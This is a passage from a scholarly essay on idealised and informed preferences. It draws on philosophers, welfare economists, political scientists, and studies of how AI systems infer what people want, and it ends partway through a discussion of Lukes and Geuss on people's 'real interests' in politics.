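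Noggle shows how easily a theory can slide from the actual person's preferences to those of an improved version. Cathy would love a cat but falsely believes that she is allergic to them. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat. Someone else would love opera but has to hear some first, and other tastes take training. A shy person might find a career as a comedian immensely rewarding, but only if she lost her shyness. In each case, a theorist may be tempted to say that the person is mistaken not to want the thing, and to give the improved version whatever the actual person lacks. If the theorist keeps doing this, the improved version will eventually have considered every possible life from the point of view of every character and ideology that the actual person could acquire.

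Cathy is about as close to wanting a cat as anyone could be without wanting one. Dave is further away, but he already has the loneliness that a cat would ease. The shy woman would have to lose part of her character before she wanted to be a comedian, and she could lose or gain other traits instead. Noggle observes that he might want a life of meditation if he became more spiritual, and a business degree if he became more worldly. We can correct a belief by asking whether it is true, but to say which character a person's wants should come from, we must already know which lives are good.

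He suspects that this shift comes from a misleading comparison with knowledge. Looking at a question from every point of view may be a good way to find the truth, because the truth is the same for everyone. But a person's good depends on who she is, and if we remove everything particular to her point of view, we may remove what made it her good. This is a strong argument against improving her character but a weak one against improving her information, since facts such as the rent on the café are the same for everyone.

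No sharp line separates informing someone from changing her, and a first night at the opera may do a little of both. But we can ask whether anything she cares about now would explain a new want. Dave's loneliness explains why he would want a cat. Sobel's love of pineapple would also be a disposition of his, but one less connected to anything he cares about now.

### Why Mara should listen

Rosati argued that a person may not care what her fully informed advisor wants for her, or share the advisor's concerns. Norlin illustrates this with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor has to sympathise with the friends to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, and may therefore want her to stop. But if she lacks that sympathy, the advice may not move her. She is like a man who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of himself would order the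 pie. Noggle quotes a critic who thinks a person could reply "So what?" to her ideal self without showing contempt for reason.

Norlin remarks that whether ordinary people would care about such advice is an empirical question. Presumably some would and some wouldn't, but that does not settle whether the advice has authority. Mara might ignore good advice about the rent because she was in a bad mood, but that would not make the advice any worse. Someone else might be impressed by anything a cleverer version of herself wanted.

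A better test is whether the advisor's reasons bear on something the person cares about. If the fault-finder is losing friends she wants to keep, the advisor can tell her so. If the only reason is that the advisor cannot bear the friends' discomfort, the fault-finder can fairly dismiss it as irrelevant to her own good, though perhaps not to how she ought to treat people.

In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo worries that getting what her perfectly rational self prefers might leave the actual person cold, or even deeply upset her. Being upset is not decisive, since going to the dentist can be upsetting too, but a person who goes usually wants to be free of toothache. It would be much more worrying if Mara spent years in a life that her rational self preferred and never found anything in it that she wanted.

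The philosopher Don Loeb and the economist Tyler Cowen object that the advisor is too different from the person she advises. Loeb, whom Fumagalli quotes, finds it "hard to see" how the advisor's motivations could be relevant to the actual person's good, even when they are on that person's behalf. Cowen says that a self with a radically different brain "is a different individual altogether" and cannot judge his welfare.

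Cowen's conclusion is too strong. A vet is very different from a dog but can judge its welfare quite well. However, the vet only finds out what is good for the dog, whereas on most full-information accounts the advisor's wants make things good for Mara. We therefore need a reason to regard those wants as Mara's, and the more the advisor differs from her, the harder it is to find one.

Sobel added a grimmer possibility in his 1994 article. Many people think they would rather die than live on after a severe brain injury, even if they would be content afterwards. A being with unlimited knowledge and imagination might see an ordinary human life similarly. If Mara-Plus had to become Mara again, she might say she would rather be dead, but it would be absurd to conclude that Mara's life was not worth living.

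A defender could answer that Mara-Plus is fully informed, so she knows that Mara's life is quite good from the inside. But she could know this and still not want to live that life. Similarly, someone may believe that she would be perfectly content with advanced dementia and still hope to die first.

Railton admits a milder form of the problem, that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires when he imagines himself in A's place. He treats this as a difficulty of measurement that calls for caution, like an interview that alters the opinions it is meant to record. But caution is not enough, because the response of A+ is our only way to tell which facts about A bear on his good. If becoming A+ distorts that response, it may pick out the wrong facts.

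### Ideals and smaller improvements

Rosati also objected that full-information accounts identify a person with the motives she happens to have, even though her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis on Rosati's arguments, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. Suppose Mara gives in whenever anyone argues with her, but wishes she stood up for herself. A Mara-Plus who enjoyed haggling with landlords would be partly the person Mara wants to become, so Mara would have a reason of her own to listen to her.

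This works for changes that the actual person would welcome, but full information may also cause changes they would not. Someone who is proud of her compassion may not want to know, in vivid detail, everything that would make her less compassionate.

Beaulieu also argues that the changes full information makes to a person's motives are beneficial, but this argument depends on the standard used to judge benefit. If the standard is the informed self's approval, the argument is circular, and a cult could defend itself the same way by pointing to its contented members. If the standard is the ideals Mara already holds, the argument is sound, but it gives authority only to the changes those ideals support.

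Idealising preferences less avoids much of this trouble. Fumagalli distinguishes ideal preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from informed preferences, which they can form from accurate information and careful judgment. He defends only informed preferences and calls the ideal version untenable. Loeb's and Cowen's objections have little force against informed preferences, because Mara would plainly still be the same person after reading the lease and spending her leave working in a café.

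Limited accounts still have trouble with the undetectable cherry allergy, and they need a standard for how much information is enough. Fumagalli lets the amount vary with the person and the choice. This is sensible, since choosing a sandwich requires little information, but somebody still has to decide how much is enough for a decision about a café. An adviser who kept sending Mara to learn more until she gave the expected answer would be choosing for her.

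### Different orders, different Maras

Suppose that before deciding about the café, Mara plans to talk to an owner who went bankrupt and to work for a fortnight in a café that is thriving. If she talks to the bankrupt owner first, she may spend the fortnight worrying about money and come home glad to be a nurse. If she works in the café first, she may have made friends with the staff by the time she meets him, and take his story as a lesson in keeping better accounts. She ends up with the same information either way, but the order may affect what she wants, even if she reasons well in both cases.

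Railton discusses this kind of problem in a footnote. He is concerned that there might be no definite fact about what A+ would want, and he suggests two ways to begin an answer. He is not troubled by the possibility that A+ might find several alternatives equally appealing, since that would mean only that more than one was best for A.

One way to get from Lonnie to Lonnie-Plus is to build the large change out of small ones. We can say with some confidence that Lonnie would no longer want to act on his craving for milk if he learned what milk would do to him. If we could say the same about each further change in his beliefs, we might be able to follow the series to Lonnie-Plus. Railton admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the end result, which he calls a big "if".

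The other suggestion is that beliefs and desires vary together. People who want very different careers or ways of life usually also have very different beliefs, and as their beliefs become more alike, so do their desires. If the description of A+ settles everything he believes, it may also settle most of what he wants, though Railton calls this another big "if".

He is right to be tentative. The correlation may exist partly because people adopt beliefs that suit the life they have chosen. Nurses, for example, may come to think the private sector is heartless. And Harsanyi's concertgoers could agree on all the facts and still differ about how much music matters compared with company.

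There is also a tension between getting a definite answer and getting one that belongs to A. If beliefs alone determined desires, fully informed people would converge on the same desires, as Smith once hoped, and the result would not be A's in particular. Railton lets other facts about A affect the result, which makes it more recognisably A's. But those facts include how A responds to new experiences, which may depend on the order in which he has them.

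Thoma argues that a person's interests can be indeterminate before she learns anything new. She imagines someone choosing a flat who cares about size, a short commute and being close to nature:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

If this person compares the flats two at a time and prefers the one with more advantages, she will prefer D to C for its size and commute. She will prefer E to D for its size and closeness to nature. But she will prefer C to E for its shorter commute and closeness to nature. Her preferences are circular, and according to the standard theory of rational choice, she should change at least one of them.

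Infante and colleagues doubt that rationality requires a complete ranking. Thoma accepts the theory for the sake of argument, but points out that the theory and the person's own wishes may not settle which preference to change. Bosanquet's method of making a person's wants consistent had the same problem. Thoma also considers it a fallacy to argue that because someone ought to have precise preferences, she must already have precise interests that an economist could measure. An economist who chooses on her behalf is likely to bring in his own values, for instance by assuming that people really prefer the healthier snack.

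We could ask the person to make up her mind. Her answer might give her a definite preference, but it would not reveal one she already had. Thoma adds that if she picks a flat only to be consistent, and her underlying wishes stay as vague as before, it may still be indeterminate which flat is in her interest.

Problems like these lead the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to question, in his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, the view that idealised wants determine what a person should value. This had been roughly his best guess, but he worries that it is circular, gives no determinate answer, and makes people too passive. A person who holds it may spend her life trying to discover what her ideal self would want, as though the answer were already there. The practical conclusion, as summarised on his podcast page, is that "you can't forever aim to approximate the self you would become",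 and that you have to create yourself, often here and now.

Carlsmith thinks what remains of the view is fairly ordinary. People can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can decide how much authority to give the results of different processes or the attitudes of different imaginary beings. Carlsmith also discusses the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolated volition, in which a powerful AI would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought faster.

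Looking for agreement is also useful when the idealised preferences are all one person's. Every informed version of Mara, whatever order she learned the facts in, would turn down a rent of 2,500 if the landlord next door were asking 1,500 for an equally good café. These versions may disagree about whether to open a café at all. On that question Mara may have to do some of what Carlsmith calls creating herself, although her choice can't change the café's finances.

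### Which preferences are Mara's

Mara's preference for the cheaper lease is hers in almost every sense. She already wants to keep her savings, so a friend who told her about the place next door could truthfully say it was what she wanted even before she heard of it. The preference also has authority for her because it comes from something she cares about and would still care about after hearing the facts.

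Agency nursing, which she has never considered, is one step further from her present wants. If she would want it on hearing that she could choose her own shifts, her wish for independence explains why. She does not quite want to be an agency nurse now, but she is disposed to want it, and the suggestion deserves her attention because she wants independence. If choosing her shifts turned out not to be what she meant by independence, she would have much less reason to consider it.

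A woman deciding whether to lease a café might come to love café life after ten years of running one, but she doesn't love it yet, so she isn't overlooking a desire she already has. That possible future love can give her a reason to sign the lease only through something she wants now, such as her curiosity about that life or her ideal of being her own boss. A preference that she would form only after living every possible life, with every possible character, has even less claim to be hers.

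This leaves out some things that would do people good. Sobel might love pineapple even though nothing he now cares about suggests pineapple in particular, and a shy person might flourish as a comedian. We can say such things would be good for people if we have grounds to think so, but we should not say people already want them.

The beans are a closer case, because Mara was fond of her grandfather long before she knew what he had done. If her mother had found the notebook in the first summer, she could truthfully have told Mara that she would want to grow the beans once she had read it, but not that she already wanted to.

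## Trying to recover informed preferences from choices and surveys

Nobody can interview a fully informed Mara, so anyone who wants to know what she would prefer has to estimate it from what the actual Mara does and says, or from what better-informed people like her do and say. Economists have mostly worked from choices and political scientists from surveys. Both need a way to tell which choices and opinions are errors, and they can't get it from the data.

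### Savings plans A and B

Economists usually treat a choice as a sign of some preference behind it. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose to do without the preference. They suggest that choices may deserve respect simply "because they are choices", whatever produced them. Their rule is:

x is unambiguously better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available.

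Suppose the hospital offers its nurses two savings plans, A and B, and allows them to decline both. In some years it enrols Mara in A unless she asks for something else, and in other years it enrols her in B. She always stays where the hospital puts her. Taking the options two at a time:

- A and no plan: Mara could have had A every year, and she never chose to have no plan. A is better.
- B and no plan: B is better, for the same reason.
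- A and B: she chose A when she could have had B, and B when she could have had A. Neither is better.

So the hospital should not leave Mara without a plan, but her choices don't show which plan it should put her in. If it made "no plan" the default and she accepted that too, even the first two rankings would disappear.

Bernheim and Rangel call a feature like the default an ancillary condition, meaning something about the situation that may affect what a person chooses but that an adviser ignores when judging how well off she will be. To tell such features from the options themselves, they suggest imagining that somebody else makes the choice for her. A red car is still red if a friend picks it, so colour is a feature of the car. The hour at which Mara decides is an ancillary condition, because it no longer applies when the friend chooses for her. They admit that people may disagree about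 which features are ancillary conditions.

One considerable merit of the rule is that it never ranks options in a circle. Suppose each option in a group were better than the next, and the last better than the first. If the person were offered all of them at once, she would have to choose one even though the option ranked above it was available. That option would then not be unambiguously better. Thoma's flat hunter, for instance, preferred D to C, E to D and C to E when she compared them in pairs. If she takes D when offered all three, then D is better than C, C is better than E, and D and E are unranked, because she has chosen each over the other. It is a little odd that D is not also better than E, but the ranking no longer forms a circle.

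The rule is also very cautious. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who buys strawberry jam whenever the shop has only one other flavour, but buys nothing when it has thirty. He may prefer to have no jam, or thirty flavours may have overwhelmed him. The rule leaves strawberry jam and no jam unranked.

The savings example resembles a real problem, since many American employers enrol staff in retirement plans at a default rate that many never change. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, found that almost any default rate could be best, depending on one's theory of why people stay put and on which of their choices one counts. They could make a fairly robust case for two rates, the highest that the employer will match and zero. Goldin and Reck quantify the same uncertainty. Employees act as if leaving the default would cost them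 something like $2,000, but their choices alone do not show how much of that is a real cost and how much is error. If less than about $120 to $180 is real, the employer should push everyone to make an active choice. If more is real, the employer should pick the default that the fewest people will want to leave.

### Which choices to leave out

If we apply the rule to all of Mara's choices, none of them can count as a mistake, including the next cigarette and the lease. She chose each option while the others were available, so none of the others can be unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an economist exclude some choices, and any judgment that Mara has made a mistake depends on which ones the economist excludes.

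It would be circular to leave out the choices that conflict with her true preferences, since those are what the economist is trying to find. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, offers a test that avoids the circle. A choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's understanding of her options, or of what they lead to, conflicts with information she has available.
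2. She would choose some other available option in a setting where she did not misunderstand.

In his example, Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has forgotten what is in them and takes the yellow one, thinking it holds bananas. That meets the first condition. Her choice is a mistake only if she would have taken the apples after looking inside, since she may prefer pears to apples anyway. What she says afterwards may help, because "I thought there were bananas in here" ties her choice to the error, while "I would have been happier with apples" could just mean she has changed her mind.

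Mara's lease meets the first condition, because the document in front of her states the rent. The second condition depends on whether she would still sign with the 2,500 figure in mind. She might, in exchange for a year as her own boss. Williams reached a similar view about the reasons she has. The test works less well for Heathwood's cherry pie example. If no doctor could have detected the allergy, the information was not available, so eating the pie was not a mistake under this test.

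Economists can check for misunderstanding without knowing what anyone prefers. Bernheim imagines a man called Norman who can buy either $10 growing at 6 percent a day for fifteen days or a promise of $24 in fifteen days. The two pay out within a few cents of each other. If Norman will pay less for the first, the difference does not show which price to trust. If he then fails a test on compound interest, economists have good reason to discard the first price and keep the second.

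A simpler way to find out what Norman wants might be to teach him about compound interest. Bernheim, Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi tried this with real subjects. The lesson clearly improved the subjects' knowledge, and they said they had used it. On average they also valued the investments more highly, as they should if people tend to underestimate compounding. But they were responding to the motivational parts of the lesson rather than its content, so they raised their valuations indiscriminately and did no better overall. When instruction changes what people want, the facts they were taught are not always the reason.

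Mara's smoking is a harder case. Bernheim and Rangel argue, from research in neuroscience, that addictive substances disrupt a system in the brain that learns which cues predict rewards. Near those cues, an addict expects too large a reward. If so, Mara's decision to buy a packet in front of a wall of cigarettes is based on bad information, and an economist should look instead at choices she makes away from the cues, such as leaving her money at home. This conflicts with Korsgaard's view that the addict is making no mistake. But it shows at most that Mara overestimates how rewarding the next cigarette will be. She might learn to correct for that and still want one.

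We also can't just ask Mara which of her choices she wants us to count. Bernheim and Rangel point out that her answer would be one more choice, made at a particular time and in a particular setting, and we would need a reason to prefer it to the others. Watson raised the same objection to second-order desires.

### More than one way to resolve a conflict

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, two economists critical of paternalism, doubt that anyone can do this sorting reliably. Suppose Mara plans in March to save 200 from her April pay, then spends it in April. An economist could call the spending a lapse and respect the plan, but could equally say that the plan was too high-minded and that she didn't appreciate what the money would buy until April. Either interpretation gives her consistent preferences. Rizzo and Whitman conclude, in a passage Fumagalli quotes, that economists often "have no means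 of determining which of the conflicting preferences" is the informed one.

Bernheim partly agrees. Many economists assume that the earlier, more patient choice shows what people really want. Bernheim wonders whether these economists are just successful workaholics who think other people should live the same way.

Fumagalli replies that people's choices are seldom too inconsistent to recover informed preferences from, since economists can often work from the large consistent part. Economists can also use other evidence, including eye-tracking, which shows whether someone looked at an option, and factual questions about what he thought the options were. Where conflict remains, they can report a range. If a man will pay 4 for a mug when asked one way and 7 when asked another, he is better off buying it at 3 and worse off buying it at 8, but between 4 and 7 it is unclear whether buying it makes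 him better off.

This answer works well for mugs. Rizzo and Whitman could accept it and say that the interesting cases fall inside the range. Eye-tracking might show that Mara never read the second page of the lease, but she may have read every page and still want the café on Saturday and the ward on Sunday. Her March plan and her April spending may not involve any misunderstanding either. Fumagalli replies that the critics overestimate the remaining ambiguity. The amount probably varies a good deal with the kind of choice.

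He also cites evidence that people will revise their inconsistent choices when someone points out the inconsistency. Letting them do so would be a better way to settle a conflict, because no economist would have to decide which choice to drop.

### Letting people take their choices back

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this in an experiment on gambling for small sums. They define a mistake as breaking a rule that a person would not have broken knowingly. Their main laboratory sample of 110 people, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, went through three stages.

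In the first stage, subjects considered six standard rules of rational choice. One is transitivity, which requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. For each rule, subjects could either let the rule pick a lottery for them or pick for themselves, and they might be paid according to the result. To test whether people would accept any rule they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each one, such as choosing C over A in the same circumstances. Subjects accepted the standard rules about 85 percent of the time and the opposites about 10 percent of the time.

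Next, everyone made 33 choices between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. A subject might choose between these:

- Black: a 20 percent chance of $10
- Grey: a 40 percent chance of $6
- White: a 20 percent chance of $7

Of the three options, black, grey and white, white is plainly worse than black. Some people picked black when all three were on offer but grey when white was missing. This breaks the rule that removing an option you did not choose should not change your choice. People who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who had not.

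In the last stage, subjects saw each rule they had endorsed next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or do neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only one of the six rules, independence. Roughly, it requires that if you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it when a coin toss first decides whether you get to play.

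| Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory (468) | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Opposite rules, laboratory (124) | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online (471) | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online (216) | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people who broke a standard rule were far more likely to correct the choice than to drop the rule, while those who broke a silly rule were more likely to drop the rule. This is fairly good evidence that many of the original choices were mistakes by the subjects' own standards. The rate of correction varied a lot by rule. Subjects corrected 78 percent of the conflicts like the one about black and grey, but only 29 percent of those in which they had picked a lottery that was worse in every respect, even though the rule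 against such picks was the one they had endorsed most often.

The online results are much less encouraging. Participants changed their choices to fit independence exactly as often as they changed them to fit its opposite. Some may have been inattentive or assumed that a rule they had accepted must be right. People who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to bring their choices into line with independence as to give it up, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. If revising a choice were a sign of better understanding, we might have expected the careful thinkers to do it more.

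The method assumes that what a person wants after seeing the conflict is closer to what she wanted all along. One participant said the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and followed the rule in all of them. The rule may have given that person a preference where there had been none. Still, the subjects decided for themselves what to give up, unlike Mara, whose wants Bosanquet made consistent for her.

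### Borrowing opinions from informed people

Some people's choices are too unreliable to use at all, as may happen in advanced dementia. Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people with sound judgment instead. Political scientists have done something similar with whole electorates. Most citizens know little about politics, and they can't be educated in the middle of a survey. Researchers therefore use the answers of well-informed people with similar backgrounds to estimate what these citizens would think if they knew more. These estimates are often called enlightened preferences.

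In its simplest form, the calculation starts with this equation, which the researcher fits to everyone in the survey:

support = a + bK + cX + d(K × X)

K is a person's political knowledge, from 0 to 1, and X stands for characteristics such as age, income, sex and occupation. The last term matters most because it lets knowledge shift opinion in different directions for different groups. The researcher then sets K to 1 for everyone, keeps X unchanged, and predicts each person's answer.

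Suppose half the public are nurses and half are landlords, and the survey asks whether the government should cap rents. Support is 0.70 − 0.25K among nurses and 0.30 + 0.10K among landlords, where K is knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1. Both groups average 0.4, so 60 percent of nurses and 34 percent of landlords favour the cap, or 47 percent overall. With K set to 1, support is 45 percent among nurses and 40 percent among landlords, or 42.5 percent overall. Ignorance has therefore raised support by 4.5 points. If Mara, a nurse, scored zero, setting K to 1 lowers her estimated chance of supporting the cap from 70 to 45 percent.

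In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels applied a method of this kind to six American presidential elections, using interviewers' ratings of how much each voter knew. On average, a voter's chance of supporting a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what the model predicted for a fully informed voter with the same characteristics. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out across the electorate. Sitting presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), Scott Althaus measured knowledge with factual questions and examined policy opinions. His simulated informed public was more liberal than the real one on many social questions and wanted a smaller and less powerful federal government.

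These figures depend on the assumption that if ignorant people learned more, they would come to think like the informed people who share their characteristics. But people don't acquire political knowledge at random. A nurse who follows politics may differ from Mara in temperament, upbringing or friends, and any of these might explain both her knowledge and her views on rent. The nurse may even have started reading about politics because she disliked rent caps. Adding characteristics to X can adjust only for differences that the survey measured. Like Harsanyi's concertgoers, people can also agree on the facts and still care about different things, and a quiz score may be a proxy for some of those differences.

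Martin Gilens (2001) avoided part of this difficulty in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* by giving facts to randomly chosen respondents, so any effect on their views must have come from the facts themselves. Respondents who were told that foreign aid took up less than one cent of every dollar the government spent became less inclined to cut it. Those who were told that crime had been falling became less keen on spending more on prisons. Gilens also found that general political knowledge was a poor substitute for knowing the particular fact. The facts had the most effect on people who already knew a lot about politics, so even they had not been fully informed about particular policies.

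An experiment like this shows how one fact changes an opinion during an interview. To estimate the effect of full information, someone would have to add up the effects of a great many facts, and the combined effect might not equal the sum. We also learn more about groups than about Mara from either method. If informed nurses divide 45 to 55 on rent caps, the model assigns her a 45 percent chance of supporting the caps, but she couldn't recognise that probability as her own opinion.

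### What behaviour cannot show

All these methods use something besides behaviour, such as a quiz or a second chance to choose. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) showed why they have to, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper is about machines that learn what people want by watching them. What a person does depends on both what she values and how she turns her values into actions. A machine can work out her values if it is built to assume that she always acts effectively, but if she may also make systematic errors, there are two unknowns and only one set of observations.

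Suppose that Mara passes a shop every evening and always buys cigarettes. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| Value of buying | Value of not buying | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option she values more | Buys |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the option she values less | Buys |
| 0 | 0 | Buys by reflex, whatever she values | Buys |

Watching her for another year would not help, because the explanations predict the same behaviour every evening. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general result that, for any behaviour and any values we attribute to a person, some way of choosing leads from those values to that behaviour.

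Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help an observer rule out the second row, even though that row seems silly. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Turning "wants to smoke and chooses well" into "wants not to smoke and chooses as badly as possible" takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost the same length. The reflex explanation is about as short as any could be, since it contains little besides the behaviour itself. The true explanation of Mara's behaviour is probably longer than all of them, because it includes her actual values and weaknesses, so an observer who always preferred the shortest explanation would probably miss it.

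Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as an error, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People make these assumptions about each other all the time. We assume that someone who screams dislikes what is happening to her, and that a smoker who throws away her cigarettes and swears has failed at something.

Bernheim uses an assumption of this kind to rule out some of the stranger explanations. He would reject any supposed distortion unless some setting removes it. He imagines an economist who notices that Norman never orders salad and proposes that Norman really prefers it but always acts out of habit. The assumption rules this out, along with the possibility that Mara values not smoking but smokes in every setting. It does not settle disputes between more plausible explanations. Bernheim also describes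 a theory on which people pick the option that scores highest on one scale from among those that score well enough on another. One economist says that the first scale measures how noticeable an option is and the second how good it is. Another says the reverse, and a third says that people care about both. All three predict the same choices but disagree about what would be good for the person choosing.

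Later researchers have asked how much an observer needs to assume. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) trained programs to learn both what simulated agents wanted and how they made decisions. Because both were unknown, the researchers either gave the program the agents' goals in some tasks or started it from the assumption that the agents were nearly rational. Learning an agent's bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the program had to use an approximate model of planning, and the resulting errors far outweighed the gains from learning the bias.

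### Telling an AI agent or showing it

People now face a practical version of this problem when they ask an AI agent, a program that acts on their behalf, to book a flight or make an investment. They can tell the agent what they want or show it their past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two approaches in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an agent that would choose for them in similar cases. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a subject's 13 choices and another the written instructions. Each copy then predicted what the subject would choose from 13 new pairs.

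The copy given the subject's past choices was right 74 percent of the time, the copy given the subject's written instructions 71 percent, and a copy given no information about the subject 65 percent. On average, two well-chosen past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. The gap seems to come from how people write instructions, because another copy was right 73 percent of the time when it followed instructions that Claude wrote after studying a subject's choices.

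The averages hide large differences between people. Showing worked better for 46 percent of subjects and telling for 28 percent, with the rest tied. When subjects had to choose which copy should act for them, 56 percent, excluding ties, picked the one that predicted them better, which is not reliably better than chance. So people may be poor judges of both what they want and how best to explain it.

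All of this measures how well an agent predicts what someone will do, not what she would want if she made no errors. Some of the lotteries were chosen to produce a familiar inconsistency. Many people prefer a guaranteed sum to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but switch to the larger one when both chances are divided by four, to 25 and 20 percent. This breaks the independence rule. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects endorsed that rule, and some changed their choices to obey it. An agent that copies the inconsistency is counted as accurate, even if the person would have reversed her choice after noticing it. Showing had its largest advantage over telling among the subjects who were most often inconsistent in this way.

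The lotteries in the second half of the experiment closely resembled those in the first, but an agent looking for café premises for Mara would have to learn from past choices that are mostly about shifts, groceries and cigarettes. She has never leased a café. The agent could ask her what she wants, and keep asking as it learned more. But Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form their preferences while answering, and that the wording and order of the questions affect the result. Mara might become cautious if the agent first asked how much rent she could bear to lose, whereas if it first asked what she would call the café, she might grow attached to the plan before considering the rent.

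## Claims about other people's real interests in politics

Suppose the nurses at Mara's hospital are voting on whether to strike for higher pay. Mara intends to vote no, and a union organiser tells her that a strike is in her real interest. If he means that the hospital can afford the rise and will agree to it within a week, she can look at its accounts. He may instead mean that she would vote yes if she were less afraid of her manager. She may not know whether that is true, but it is still a claim about her. He may also mean that nurses would want to strike if they understood their place in the economy. In that case, nothing Mara could tell him about herself would count against his claim.

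### What a class would want

Lukacs (1920), in *Class Consciousness*, made a claim like that about whole classes. He was a Hungarian Marxist, and he thought that what workers happened to believe was a poor guide to what their class would do in history. His procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Find a typical position in the system of production, such as that of the wage-earner.
2. Suppose that the people in it could assess their situation, the interests that arise from it, and how these bear on the whole structure of society.
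3. Infer the thoughts and feelings they would then have.
4. Attribute, or "impute", those thoughts and feelings to the class.

For Lukacs, imputed class consciousness is "neither the sum nor the average" of what the members of a class think. The political scientists who estimate enlightened preferences at least hold each person's age, sex and income fixed and start from answers that well-informed people have actually given, whereas Lukacs holds fixed only a person's place in production. He thought it important to study what people actually thought and wanted, but only as raw material for historical analysis, so a survey showing that workers were contented would not have made him doubt his account.

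Lukács attributes this consciousness to the class and says nothing about what any particular worker wants. The theory becomes dangerous when somebody has to speak for the class, a role he gave to the Communist Party in other essays of the period. A miner who is told that the miners' consciousness favours revolution might answer that he is a miner and does not favour it. His answer would not refute the theory, which is a good reason not to use the theory to tell him what his interests are. In a preface written in 1967, Lukács conceded that it would have been a miracle if this imputed consciousness had ever turned into revolutionary action.

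### Power over what people want

In *Power*, first published in 1974, Lukes (2005) asks how the powerful secure willing compliance. Earlier political scientists had measured power by seeing who won open disagreements. Robert Dahl studied decisions in New Haven on matters such as urban renewal and party nominations, found that different groups won on different issues, and concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up for decision. Lukes argued further that if the powerful can shape what other people believe and want, there may be no grievance to keep off the agenda.

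Nobody could observe a conflict in such a case, so Lukes had to explain how one could exist. In a passage that the blog post *lukes on power* (2010) quotes, he calls it a "latent conflict" between the interests of the powerful and the real interests of the people they exclude. Without some account of real interests, he could not distinguish a company town whose residents have been manipulated from one whose residents are content.

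His best-known example comes from the American political scientist Matthew Crenson, who compared two steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, where one company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, did not act until 1962. Crenson argued that the company hardly needed to oppose a law, because its reputation for power discouraged people from raising the issue. A claim about real interests is easy to defend here, since almost everyone would rather not breathe poison if they can keep their jobs. But a steelworker in Gary may have hated the smoke and kept quiet because he feared for his job, in which case the company had power over what he said without changing what he wanted.

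Lukes takes a list of other possible explanations from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who asked why people put up with domination that hurts them:

- They are resisting all the time, but covertly.
- They get enough in return to make them acquiesce.
- They want other things, such as esteem, that tie them to the system.
- They do not know their true interests.
- Force and inertia hold them in place.
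- Resistance costs too much, or they lack the means.

Tilly's final answer was "All of the above", and Lukes agrees that the explanations can combine. But only one of the six requires people to be mistaken about their interests. Mara might vote no because she can't afford a week without wages, or because she hopes to become a ward sister and doesn't want to annoy the people who will decide on the promotion.

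This undermines a common argument. Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, describes a Marxist who reasons that society is oppressive, that its members accept it, and that they must therefore suffer from false consciousness. He calls the inference highly dubious, even if we grant that the society is oppressive. He has no objection in principle to a theorist who claims to know better than the people she studies. He points out that we often decide we were wrong to think or feel as we did, and that we can make the same judgment about others if we can justify it. This is fair, but it matters whether the person being judged agrees. When Mara decides that she was wrong last year, she has changed her own mind, whereas the organiser thinks she is wrong while she still disagrees with him.

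### Two tests for a critic

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the American philosopher Raymond Geuss looked for a way to justify such judgments. The book is about the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who wanted to do more than describe society. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes him as saying that a critical theory aims at "making agents aware of hidden coercion" so that they can work out for themselves where their true interests lie. He distinguished a person's interests from her desires. According to *On Needs and Interests* (2006), a reader's notes on the book, he held that talk of her interests is about how her desires "could be rationally integrated" into a good life.

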